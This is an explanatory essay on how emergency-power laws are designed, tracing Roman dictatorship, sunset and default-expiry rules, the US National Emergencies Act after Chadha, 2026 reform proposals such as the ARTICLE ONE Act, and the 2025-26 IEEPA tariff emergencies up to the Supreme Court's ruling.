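# Emergency powers design: sunset clauses, legislative consent and the risk of abuse

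## What emergency powers are and how laws try to limit them

An emergency power is authority that a government may use only after someone has declared an emergency or found that emergency conditions exist. The usual ones let ministers restrict movement, ban assemblies and strikes, censor the press, search homes without a warrant and use soldiers inside the country. Some constitutions also let the government delay elections, according to *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on democratic institutions. A state of emergency is the period in which these powers are available. In *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*, Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues (2020) define it as a temporary situation in which the executive gets exceptional powers to overcome a fundamental threat to the country. They wrote as members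 of the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, and they add that ordinary law must be too weak to deal with the threat.

About 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). France wrote the first modern ones in 1795. Spain and then the new Latin American republics followed the French model, and 171 countries had emergency provisions by 2013. In early May 2020, during the first wave of Covid, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency, according to the introduction to Bjørnskov and Voigt's book *State of Emergency*.

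A government can have emergency powers even if its constitution doesn't mention them. Attila Horváth (2025) read forty European constitutions for *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* and found that only those of Monaco and Bosnia and Herzegovina don't mention emergencies. But France's best-known emergency regime, the *état d'urgence*, rests on an ordinary act of parliament. The US Constitution has no emergency clause, as the legal scholar Michael McConnell (2026) points out in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, and presidents rely largely on statutes.

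A pre-authorised power is one that legislators write into law before a crisis and that stays dormant until something triggers it. Alivizatos and colleagues recommend that parliaments pass emergency laws in normal times, and that officials draft even the decrees in advance where they can, so that people can debate the balance without hurry. Bills from 2026 would create a pre-authorised power over artificial intelligence, letting governments order a company to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system. If parties agreed on such a power before an AI crisis, would it protect a collective response or help someone concentrate power?

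### Why write such powers into law at all

The first reason for emergency powers is speed. A legislature has to assemble, debate and vote. Alexander Hamilton defended a one-person executive partly because it could supply "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". Niccolò Machiavelli had made a similar point about republics in the sixteenth century, in *That the authority of the dictator did good and not harm*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*. He argued that their magistrates and councils need one another's agreement for most things, and that some dangers leave no time to reach it.

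Machiavelli also argued that a republic with no lawful way to act fast in a crisis must either follow its constitution and be destroyed or break it to survive. He disliked the second option almost as much as the first, because an illegal act that saves the state sets a precedent that people with worse aims will later cite. On this view, an emergency provision protects the law because well-meaning officials do not have to break it.

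Democracy Reporting International's *Covid-19 and States of Emergency in Europe* argues that formally declaring an emergency is better than restricting rights heavily without one, because a declaration makes clear to everyone that a special regime is in place for a limited time. In 2020, however, Norway's parliament chose not to trigger a state of emergency and instead passed a special law that let the government depart from many other laws by ordinance.

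The objection to emergency powers is that they are attractive to whoever holds them. During the Korean War, US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the Founders probably suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". In 1930, a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic shortly after Rafael Trujillo became president. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, he used the disaster as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law. He ruled for decades. Because the hurricane was a real emergency, a rule requiring one would not have stopped him. Limits on how long the powers lasted and how he could use them might have had a better chance. The best-known early limits of that sort are Roman.

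### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls, elected for a year, normally led the Roman Republic. In a crisis, one of them could name someone else dictator, who outranked every other magistrate and took charge of a specific task. According to Machiavelli, the dictator could decide without consulting anyone and punish without appeal, but he could not strip the senate or the people of their rights or remake the city's institutions. The Greek historian Appian wrote in *Civil Wars* that the office was for "six months only".

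The model dictator was Cincinnatus. Livy tells his story in a passage titled *How Cincinnatus Saved a Roman Army* in a 1913 collection. In his account, an enemy had surrounded a Roman army in 458 BC, and the Senate's envoys found Cincinnatus working on his small farm. He called up every man of military age, broke the siege and resigned on the sixteenth day of a six-month appointment. Livy wrote more than four centuries after the supposed events and often passed on legends, so the story is better evidence of what Romans admired than of what happened.

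The six-month limit is disputed. Mark Wilson's book on the office, which BMCR's review of *Dictator* (2022) summarises, accepts that the limit may have bound the first dictators but argues that it probably fell out of use. Some later dictators stayed longer. The rule they did keep was to resign as soon as the task was done. Among 66 known cases, Wilson finds only one dictator who tried to outstay his mandate. He attributes this compliance to the dictator's isolation before the whole community, with no loyal army of his own, though the reviewer thinks the point about the army is debatable. If Wilson is right, the limit worked largely because of where power lay in Rome, and much less because of a date in a statute. Later Romans still remembered the six months. In Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, a speaker in the debate over a special command for Pompey cites them as a rule that "our fathers"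 kept.

Lucius Cornelius Sulla broke the limits on both a dictator's term and his task. After he won a civil war, the Romans voted him dictator in 82 BC for as long as he pleased, to make whatever laws he thought best and put the state in order. This task was so broad that it had no obvious end. Appian wrote that earlier dictators had ruled for short periods, but under Sulla the office became unlimited "and so an absolute tyranny". Sulla nevertheless resigned in 79 BC. Julius Caesar took a ten-year dictatorship in 46 BC and a perpetual one early in 44 BC, weeks before his assassination.

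Machiavelli blamed the prolonged terms and defended the office of dictator, arguing that a man with enough power will always find himself a title. He is probably right about the old dictatorship. But Sulla's appointment shows that a vote limits an emergency ruler only if the voters can safely refuse. An assembly approved it, and Appian called the vote a "pretence of an election" because the voters had no real choice.

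### Eight questions about any emergency law

Modern emergency laws have more parts than the Roman rule, and the same eight questions will take any of them apart:

1. Who declares the emergency?
2. What is the trigger, meaning the event or official finding that makes the power available?
3. Who must approve, and by what majority?
4. How long does the emergency last?
5. What happens if nobody votes?
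6. Which rights can the government never suspend?
7. Who reviews the declaration and the acts that follow from it?
8. What happens afterwards to the orders, the offices and the people affected?

Usually one person has the power to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that 81 percent of emergency constitutions gave this power to the head of state in 2017, up from 59 percent in 1950. Constitutions also allow emergencies on more grounds than they used to. Disasters appeared in 6.9 percent of emergency constitutions in 1950 and 37.6 percent in 2017, and about a quarter now accept a "general danger", which leaves much to the judgment of whoever declares the emergency. Alivizatos and colleagues would reserve emergencies for exceptional threats and exclude dangers that modern societies always face, such as common crime and sporadic terrorism, but they concede that nobody can draw that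 line in the abstract.

Legislative consent means that the legislature must vote for a state of emergency before it can begin or continue. In 2017, 56 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions required approval from someone other than the person declaring the emergency. Most often this was a chamber of the legislature, though in some countries the cabinet's approval was enough. The Venice Commission members would prefer that a declaration have no force until parliament approves it. In very urgent cases, they would let it take effect at once if it goes to parliament immediately and parliament can repeal it.

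A prime minister with a secure majority can win a simple majority vote without the opposition. A supermajority, meaning a required share above one half such as 60 percent or two thirds, usually requires some opposition votes. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes raising the required share the longer an emergency lasts. These voting rules don't help if the executive can dissolve the legislature, and in 2017 only 15 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions expressly barred dissolution during an emergency.

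Most constitutions do not both limit how long an emergency can last and require the legislature to approve an extension. Just under 19 percent of the constitutions in a 1979 survey had both rules, and the share had risen to 35.9 percent by 2017. Ordinary statutes may supply these rules where the constitution does not.

About 69 percent of constitutions let the government suspend some rights. Far fewer, almost 26 percent in 2010, list rights that it must leave alone. Human rights treaties fill part of the gap. They let a state derogate from, or temporarily suspend, certain guarantees, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Under both the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may not suspend the right to life or the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal law. Under the Covenant, a state must also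 officially proclaim the emergency before it can lawfully derogate.

Either the legislature or the courts can review a government's use of emergency powers. In the French tradition of the state of siege, parliament oversees the government during the emergency. In the British tradition of martial law, the ordinary courts judge the government's conduct after the emergency ends, which may be too late to help people detained during it. American courts have a mixed record of limiting emergency powers. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court ruled that the army could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open, but the Civil War had already ended. In *Korematsu* (1944), during the Second World War, it upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

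Drafters of emergency provisions can easily forget to address what happens after an emergency. Some constitutions cancel all emergency decrees when the emergency ends, and some forbid constitutional amendments while it lasts. The state of emergency that President Erdoğan declared in Turkey after the failed coup of July 2016 shows why those rules exist. Under it, Bjørnskov and Voigt write, he dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to give the president more power. An end date on the emergency does not by itself reverse such changes.

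### When the legislature does not vote

The fifth of the eight questions can determine whether an emergency ends, even though it looks the most technical. If the legislature does nothing, the emergency ends under expiry by default but goes on under continuation by default.

Whether emergency powers expire or continue by default determines which side must win a vote to get its way. Suppose a president declares an emergency, and the law allows a 100-seat chamber to decide on day 30 whether it should continue. Any decision needs 51 votes. Forty-five members want the emergency to continue, 40 want it to end, and 15 don't want to take a public position. Neither side has a majority, so the leaders never call a vote. Under expiry by default, the powers end on day 31, even though more members wanted to keep them than to end them. If the powers continue by default, they remain in force, possibly for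 years, even though 55 members never supported keeping them.

The effect of a supermajority requirement depends on whether the votes are needed to renew an emergency or to end it. If a 100-member legislature needs 60 votes to renew an emergency, any 41 members can end it by withholding their support. If it needs 60 votes to end the emergency, any 41 members can keep it in force.

Emergency powers that expire by default may lapse when people most need them, because a flood, a war or an epidemic can keep members from meeting to renew them. Expiry by default also does not restrain a government with 60 loyal members, who can turn up every month and vote yes. It helps when a legislature is too divided, timid or busy to end the powers itself, but other safeguards are needed when the legislature is obedient.

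### A sunset on the declaration and a sunset on the law

A sunset clause ends a law, a power or a declaration on a set date unless someone renews it. Politicians who promise a sunset may mean either of two very different things.

A sunset clause can apply to an emergency declaration or to the law that grants the power to make one. For example, an act might let a health minister declare an epidemic emergency for 30 days at a time. When the 30 days run out, that emergency ends, but the act remains in force, and unless it says otherwise the minister can sign a new declaration the next day. If the act itself expires after two years, the minister can no longer declare emergencies under it. The drafters also have to say what happens to any emergency still running when the act expires.

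Who can renew a declaration matters just as much. When a sunset clause requires a legislative vote for renewal, the declaration expires unless the legislature extends it, but an executive who can renew it alone may need little more than a signature. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and every president since has extended it, as McConnell notes.

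A sunset clause on the law makes legislators reconsider whether the power still fits the danger, and often it does not. When Covid arrived, many European states that already had wide emergency laws passed new ones, which suggests to Alivizatos and colleagues that few found the existing laws adequate. But this kind of sunset poses a particular risk for a pre-authorised power, because the law may expire in a quiet year, when legislators have little reason to renew it, and a crisis may come the next year.

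## The US National Emergencies Act and how Congress lost its veto

By 1973, the United States had been in a declared national emergency for forty years, and nobody in government knew how much power that gave the president. Senators Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, and Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, came across the problem almost by accident. They were uneasy about how freely presidents had taken the country into Vietnam and Cambodia, and they wanted to know what would happen if Congress ended the emergency that President Truman had declared in December 1950, during the Korean War. They thought it was the only one in force. The Senate gave them a special committee, with four members from each party, to investigate.

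The committee soon found three more. President Roosevelt had declared the oldest on 9 March 1933 to deal with a banking crisis. President Nixon had declared the other two, over a postal strike in March 1970 and over currency and trade in August 1971. Nobody had a full list of the powers these emergencies made available, so the committee's staff made one. They searched the Air Force's computer tape of the federal code for words such as "invasion" and "national defense", then checked several thousand results by hand. The *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, 1973) counts 470 provisions. They let the president seize property, send troops abroad, restrict travel, institute martial law and take control of all transport and communications. The two chairmen wrote that together these powers were enough "to rule the country without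 reference to normal constitutional processes".

Presidents had also used old powers for purposes Congress never intended. An 1861 law let the cavalry in the West buy feed for its horses while Congress was out of session. Later presidents used it to pay for marines in Lebanon and troops in Southeast Asia. Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a 1917 law about trading with wartime enemies, and President Johnson used the same law in 1968 to control what American companies invested abroad.

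In its final report, the committee, by then renamed the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), put much of the blame on Congress. Legislators had passed most of these laws in a hurry and without an end date. In 1933, the House of Representatives approved Roosevelt's banking bill after 38 minutes of debate, with a single copy of the text on the floor.

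### What the 1976 Act set up

The committee's first bill, from August 1974, would have made emergencies end automatically. In October, before the bill passed the Senate, senators agreed a compromise with the Ford administration that replaced automatic termination with a review by Congress every six months. Emergencies would therefore continue by default, which led to much of what later went wrong.

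The House passed its version in September 1975 by 388 votes to 5, adding a rule that an emergency would lapse each year unless the president publicly renewed it. President Ford signed the National Emergencies Act on 14 September 1976, which gave government departments two years to stop relying on the four old emergencies.

Under the Act, a president declares an emergency by proclamation, without a vote in Congress. The Act does not define "emergency". The proclamation gives the president no emergency powers until he names the statutes that he or his officials will use, in the proclamation or in a later executive order. The president must then keep an index of significant orders, send the orders to Congress, and report the emergency's cost every six months.

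The president can renew an emergency each year with very little effort. Under the U.S. Code, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress. The notice only has to state that the emergency will continue.

The Act requires each chamber to meet every six months "to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. It also gave Congress the power to end the emergency at any time, with a fast-track procedure that forces a vote within a set number of days so that leaders cannot stall a measure. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution, and the full chamber must vote within three days after that. The other chamber then follows the same timetable. If both chambers keep to it and agree on the wording, they need at most 36 days.

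Under the original Act, Congress could end an emergency by passing a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers and never goes to the president. This was a legislative veto, a vote by which a legislature cancels an executive act without the executive's signature. With everyone present, 51 senators and 218 representatives could have ended any emergency.

### *Chadha* and the 34 senators

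The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain in the United States. A statute let either chamber of Congress cancel such a decision, and in 1975 the House cancelled this one. The Court ruled by seven votes to two that the House had in effect made law, which under the Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same text and the president to have the chance to sign or veto it.

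The House had failed both parts of this test because it acted alone and sent nothing to the president. A concurrent resolution ending an emergency would pass the first part, since both chambers vote for it, but it isn't sent to the president either. Congress therefore had to rewrite the Act, along with dozens of other laws.

Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution in 1985, on Mathias's proposal. Like a bill, a joint resolution goes to the president to sign or veto after both chambers pass it. Mathias argued that little would change in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) quotes him as saying that if majorities in both chambers wanted an emergency to end and the president disagreed, "we are at the same point of impasse" under either kind of resolution.

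This seems wrong as an account of the 1976 Act, under which there was no impasse because the majority won. Mathias had a stronger case when he said that Congress needed a procedure that would survive in court. But instead of choosing a joint resolution to terminate, Congress could have gone back to the automatic ending in his 1974 bill and required a new law to keep an emergency going. That would comply with *Chadha*, because a law extending an emergency goes to the president, who would presumably sign it.

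The 1985 change greatly raised the number of votes Congress needs to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. The president can veto a resolution ending it, and Congress needs two thirds of those voting in each chamber to override the veto, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. So 34 senators can keep an emergency in force even if the other 66 and the entire House want to end it.

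A bill from 2026, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would turn this around. An emergency would end after 30 days unless both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it, so a failed majority vote in one chamber would be enough to stop it. With every member present and voting, the three rules compare like this:

| Rule | If Congress does nothing | Votes that end an emergency the president wants to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
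| Original Act, before *Chadha* | It continues | 51 senators and 218 representatives |
| Act since 1985 | It continues | 67 senators and 290 representatives |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | It ends after 30 days | 51 senators or 218 representatives |

The special committee took its main principle from Justice Jackson's 1952 opinion on Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Jackson thought a free country could live with emergency powers only if someone other than the executive using them controlled them. Since 1985, however, the president has been able to veto Congress's attempts to end those powers.

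### What Congress did with the Act

Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that the six-month reviews meant "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves" to deal with emergencies, but Congress rarely held them. The Congressional Research Service found two early reviews, both in 1980, by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, Frank Church, had helped to write the Act. The committee reviewed President Carter's emergency over Iran and decided each time to leave it in place. The next discussion of ending an emergency that the Service found in the public record was in 2005.

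The Act's wording made reviews easy to skip. Both chambers must "meet to consider a vote", which does not quite require them to vote, and they have treated this as an option for when a member introduces a resolution. The Act also sets no penalty for missing a review, and the emergency continues regardless.

In October 2005, Representative George Miller introduced a resolution to end the emergency that President George W. Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina. It seems to have been the first such resolution. Bush revoked the emergency himself on the fourteenth day, one day before the committee's deadline, and Miller let his resolution drop. The prospect of a forced vote may have contributed to Bush's decision, though other pressures could also explain the timing.

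Neither chamber voted on ending an emergency until 2019, more than 42 years after Ford signed the Act. On 15 February 2019, after Congress refused to fund as much border wall as he wanted, President Trump declared an emergency on the southern border that gave the Defense Department extra authority to build the wall. The House voted 245 to 182 for a resolution to end the emergency. The Republican-controlled Senate passed it by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the required two thirds.

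Congress tried again six months later. This time the Senate went first, passing a second resolution by 54 to 41, and the House followed by 236 to 174. Trump vetoed it in October, and the Senate failed to override the veto, with 53 votes in favour and 36 against. Majorities had now voted against Trump six times, four times on passage and twice on overriding his vetoes, but the emergency remained in force until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

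The fight over the Covid emergency exposed another weakness, which is that a majority in either chamber can switch off the fast-track procedure for resolutions to end an emergency. Trump had declared the emergency on 13 March 2020, and Biden kept it going. In May 2021, Representative Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, introduced a resolution to end it. The Democratic majority in the House adopted a rule that switched off the fast track for that resolution. Two days later Gosar introduced the same text under a new number, and the majority switched off the procedure for every resolution on the Covid emergency. This was lawful because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. The Senate voted 48 to 47 in March 2022 to end the emergency, but the House did not act on the resolution.

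Republicans won control of the House later that year, and in early 2023 both chambers passed a resolution ending the Covid emergency. Biden signed it on 10 April, although his administration had planned to let the emergency run until May. Members of Congress had introduced 16 termination resolutions by February 2025, before the disputes over President Trump's tariffs, and only this one became law. It succeeded because Biden was already close to ending the emergency and chose not to veto the resolution.

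Presidents kept declaring emergencies and renewing old ones. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, counted 51 in force in the autumn of 2026, up from the four that had alarmed the special committee. Emergency declarations give presidents access to more than 130 statutory provisions, according to the center's report by Weiser (2026), *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power*. The oldest emergency still in force, which Carter declared over Iran, has lasted 47 years.

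An earlier Brennan Center guide (2019) listed 136 provisions. Some are trivial, such as one that lets Coast Guard officials act as notaries. Others are alarming. The guide lists a power to shut down or take over radio stations, and another to suspend a ban on testing chemical and biological weapons on people without their knowledge. These totals are not directly comparable with the 470 provisions of 1973, because the older list also covered wartime powers.

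Most of the 51 emergencies are sanctions programmes against foreign governments, companies and individuals, and few Americans would notice if they ended. But the Act lets a president name further statutes in a later executive order, so he or she could, in principle, use an old emergency to invoke a power that has little to do with it.

### The reform proposals of 2026

Representatives Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) in the House on 20 August. The name refers to the part of the Constitution that gives Congress the power to make laws. To justify the bill, Roy pointed to the Covid years and to "unelected bureaucrats" in the press release *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), while Cohen complained in his own release, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring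 Congressional Approval* (2026), that an emergency from the Carter years was still in effect. An earlier version of the bill passed a House committee in September 2024 but never became law.

Under the bill, a president could still declare an emergency alone and use the powers immediately. The declaration would expire after 30 days, not counting the day of the proclamation, unless both chambers passed a joint resolution of approval and the president signed it.

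Congress would approve the powers as well as the emergency. The president would list the statutes he wanted to use, and members could strike any of them from the resolution. Congress could therefore agree that a flood is an emergency and still refuse the power to take over radio stations. Members could also add statutes from the president's list but make no other amendments, so they could not attach unrelated demands.

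An approved emergency would expire one year after the president reported it to Congress, and each further year would need both an executive order and another vote. If Congress did not approve, the president could not declare a new emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of his term. This would stop him from signing a new proclamation on day 31, though people might still argue about what counts as the same circumstances.

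Under the bill, when an emergency ended, the government would also have to return any money it had moved under the emergency but not yet committed, and contracts it had signed under emergency authority would terminate. A half-built border wall, for example, would stay unfinished unless Congress voted to pay for the rest.

The ARTICLE ONE Act has a large exemption for emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president block transactions and freeze assets in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. These emergencies would stay under the present rules, including the president's veto. If a president added even one power from another statute, the 30-day limit would apply to the emergency. The exemption probably exists because most current emergencies are IEEPA sanctions, and Congress would otherwise face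 dozens of renewal votes a year. But it would also keep major uses of emergency power outside the limit. President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs in 2025, until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it does not authorise them.

It is unclear whether the bill would cover Cohen's own example, Carter's Iran emergency, which is an IEEPA emergency. One clause subjects renewals of existing emergencies to the new yearly vote, with no exception for IEEPA. Another limits the new rules to emergencies that use some power outside IEEPA. If the second clause prevails, the Iran emergency, which Cohen wants to end, would continue as before.

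The Brennan Center's proposal has the same basic timetable of 30 days, then one-year extensions that Congress must approve. It would also have Congress rewrite individual emergency statutes, including IEEPA. The legal scholar Ilya Somin quotes the plan at length in *New Brennan Center Report on Curbing Executive Power* (2026) and largely agrees with it, though he notes that the centre is well to his left.

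Somin and Joshua Braver of the University of Wisconsin propose a stricter plan in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), published in Just Security. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), a declaration would last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, and continuing it would take new legislation. The plan would not exempt IEEPA. Actions under IEEPA would end after 30 or 60 days unless Congress extended them, and the government could not use it to impose sanctions on democratic allies.

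In the abstract of a longer chapter, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), the two scholars also argue that reform needs "nondeferential judicial review" as well as new laws. Courts would decide for themselves whether a threat was really unusual and extraordinary, instead of taking the president's word for it. That could help restrain a president with a loyal majority in Congress, which a time limit can't do. But judges would be second-guessing the president about foreign threats, often with less information than he has.

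### Would a 30-day limit tie a president's hands?

One objection to these plans is that a president could lose vital powers during a war or an epidemic because Congress was deadlocked or scattered. The ARTICLE ONE Act partly addresses this. If an attack or another emergency makes it physically impossible for Congress to meet, the 30 days begin only when it does meet. The bill also limits debate in the Senate, where 41 of the 100 members can normally block a measure by refusing to end discussion. Without that limit, 41 senators could end any emergency by blocking its approval.

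The timetable is workable but not generous. A committee would have 10 days to deal with a resolution of approval, and if one chamber passed it, the other could take it up without sending it to committee. Under Somin and Braver's shorter limit, the emergency could expire by the time a committee had used its full 10 days, so their plan would need a faster procedure.

The drafting is weaker on recesses. If Congress is in recess when the president declares an emergency, the bill requires the majority leaders to call members back, but only if the minority leaders agree. An opposition leader might refuse and let the deadline pass. This is a strange provision for an emergency law, though the danger is limited because the Constitution separately allows the president to summon Congress on extraordinary occasions.

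The special committee answered the same worry in 1976 by saying that Britain had fought the Second World War on powers that Parliament granted for no more than 30 days at a time. That looks like a mistake, because Britain's main wartime statute, the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939, ran for a year at a time and lapsed unless both Houses asked for an extension. Britain's experience still supports regular renewal in wartime, but it is better evidence for the yearly vote than for the initial 30-day period.

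If members had voted the same way under the ARTICLE ONE Act, the border emergency would have ended by 17 March 2019, since majorities in both chambers opposed it. Supporters of the bill see this as the ideal case, because Congress had considered and rejected the president's request for money, and he used an emergency to get round that decision.

The Covid emergency is a harder case for the reformers. It let health officials waive some of the usual requirements for federal health programmes. If the Senate's 48 to 47 vote of March 2022 had been a vote on renewal, those waivers would have ended more than a year earlier than they did, perhaps with little time for hospitals to adjust. Congress could have kept them by passing an ordinary law, which is what the reformers would prefer two years into an epidemic. But the same 41 senators could block an ordinary bill.

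Neither vote shows exactly how senators would have voted if the result had been binding. In 2019 they knew that Trump would veto the resolution, and in 2022 they knew that the House would ignore theirs. It is easier to vote against an emergency when the vote will not end it. Some of the twelve Republicans might have stayed with Trump if their votes would have stopped the wall, and some senators who voted to end the Covid emergency might have kept it going if their votes would have ended the waivers.

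Critics can also argue that approval would become a party vote. The president's party will probably approve what he wants if it controls both chambers, while an opposing party that controls one could reject a real emergency just to see him fail. Such a refusal seems less likely in the first weeks of an obvious crisis. In March 2020, with Trump in the White House and an election eight months away, the Senate passed the main Covid relief bill by 96 votes to 0. The risk is greater later, once people disagree about whether the crisis is over.

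The ARTICLE ONE Act would not remove the first danger, because a president with loyal majorities would win approval every year. Under current law, however, he needs only 34 senators to sustain his veto, and usually not even those, because nobody calls a vote. The bill would require him to win a majority in each chamber within a month, so members who stayed quiet would no longer be helping him. This would probably matter most when his own party was uneasy, as it was over the border wall.

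## The US tariff emergencies of 2025 and 2026

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the 1977 law behind most current US emergencies. It succeeded the 1917 law on trading with wartime enemies. To use IEEPA, a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. The president can then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Presidents used this power to freeze assets and ban trade, such as imports of diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, but it does not mention tariffs, and no president had used it to impose one before 2025.

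### How emergencies became tariffs

On 1 February 2025, President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China. He ordered a 25 percent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. In April he declared another emergency, this time over "large and persistent" trade deficits, and ordered a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries.

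IEEPA sets no maximum rate and requires no prior inquiry, so Trump changed the tariffs whenever he liked. Chief Justice John Roberts listed some of the changes in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump doubled the drug-trafficking tariff on Chinese goods after a month. In April 2025 he raised the trade-deficit tariff on them from 34 to 84 percent and, the next day, to 125 percent, bringing the total tariff on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. Later he exempted beef, coffee and tea from the trade-deficit tariffs.

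Some of Trump's tariff changes had little to do with the threat he had declared. He had justified the tariffs on Canada by citing the flow of fentanyl over the border. In October 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada and announced a tariff increase of another 10 percentage points because of an advertisement, according to *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*, an article on Senator Tim Kaine's website.

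### The Senate votes, and the House stops the calendar

Under the National Emergencies Act, a senator can force a vote on a joint resolution to end an emergency, though the president can veto it. Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and his allies repeatedly forced such votes. The table shows the results and the one vote the House eventually held.

| Date | Chamber | Emergency | Votes to end it | Votes to keep it |
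| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 April 2025 | Senate | Drugs from Canada | 51 | 48 |
| 30 April 2025 | Senate | Trade deficits | 49 | 49 |
| 28 October 2025 | Senate | Brazil | 52 | 48 |
| 29 October 2025 | Senate | Drugs from Canada | 50 | 46 |
| 30 October 2025 | Senate | Trade deficits | 51 | 47 |
| 11 February 2026 | House | Drugs from Canada | 219 | 211 |

The tied resolution failed and the rest passed. Trump had declared the Brazilian emergency in July 2025, partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, who was his ally. Four Republicans (Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Mitch McConnell and Rand Paul) voted with the Democrats on both Canadian resolutions (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

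None of the Senate's resolutions reached Trump, because the House did not take them up. The fast-track procedure gives a committee 15 calendar days to act and the full chamber three more. In March 2025, as House Republicans prepared to debate a bill to keep the government open, the Rules Committee added a clause about emergencies to the rule for that debate, according to Roll Call (2025). Under the clause, no remaining day of the 2025 session would "constitute a calendar day" for resolutions on the 1 February emergencies, so the 15-day deadline could not expire that session even though the House kept meeting.

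On 9 April the House did the same for the trade-deficit emergency, this time for every day until 30 September. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objected that the House was circumventing the Act. Timothy Kennedy, a New York Democrat, had proposed *H. Res. 304* (2025) to make the days count again, but it did not advance. In September the House renewed the block by 213 votes to 211, and three Republicans voted against it, Reason reported.

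Democrats had suspended the same procedure in 2021 to protect the Covid emergency, so both parties have been willing to set aside the forced vote. The Republican method also let nervous members help keep the tariffs without voting on them, because the formal vote was on how to debate a spending bill.

The block lapsed at the end of January 2026. On 10 February Republican leaders tried to restore it until 31 July, and Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the Supreme Court needed time to rule first, according to The Washington Times (2026). Thomas Massie, Don Bacon and Kevin Kiley, all Republicans, joined every Democrat to defeat the attempt. The next day the House voted to end the Canadian emergency, with six Republicans in favour and one Democrat against.

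Trump responded on social media that any Republican who voted against tariffs would "seriously suffer the consequences come Election time" (Fortune, 2026). The resolution went to the Senate Finance Committee, and nine days later the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs, so he did not need to use his veto. If he had vetoed the resolution, the House would have needed 68 more votes to override him.

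By then majorities in both chambers had voted against the same emergency, but they had never passed the same text. The Senate's October resolution had been at the House desk since the end of that month, according to The Lobby News' *S.J.Res. 77* tracking page. The House passed a different resolution, so the Senate would have had to vote a third time before anything reached Trump. If the emergency had needed approval from both chambers, the Senate's first vote, in April 2025, would have ended it.

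These counts may understate how many members disliked the tariffs. In *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*, the Council on Foreign Relations argues that many House Republicans opposed them privately but saw no reason to anger Trump over a measure he would veto anyway. They could also hope that the Supreme Court would strike the tariffs down. The certainty of a veto can therefore discourage opposition, but it can also make opposition less risky, as it may have done for some senators in the border wall votes of 2019. A binding vote would have given these House Republicans more reason to oppose the tariffs openly, although Trump would also have pressed them harder.

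### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

Seven small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs in the two cases. An appeals court ruled in August 2025 that the tariffs were unlawful, but the government kept collecting them for almost six more months while the case continued. By the time the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026, the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

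The Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do to foreign trade and property, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and none is about raising revenue. In other laws that let presidents set tariffs, Congress has used words like "duty" and has usually limited the rate, the duration or both.

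The government argued that the power to regulate imports included the power to tax them, but it could not name another statute in which "regulate" had that meaning. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, may regulate the trading of shares but may not tax it. Roberts also pointed out that the same phrase in IEEPA lets a president "regulate" exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing.

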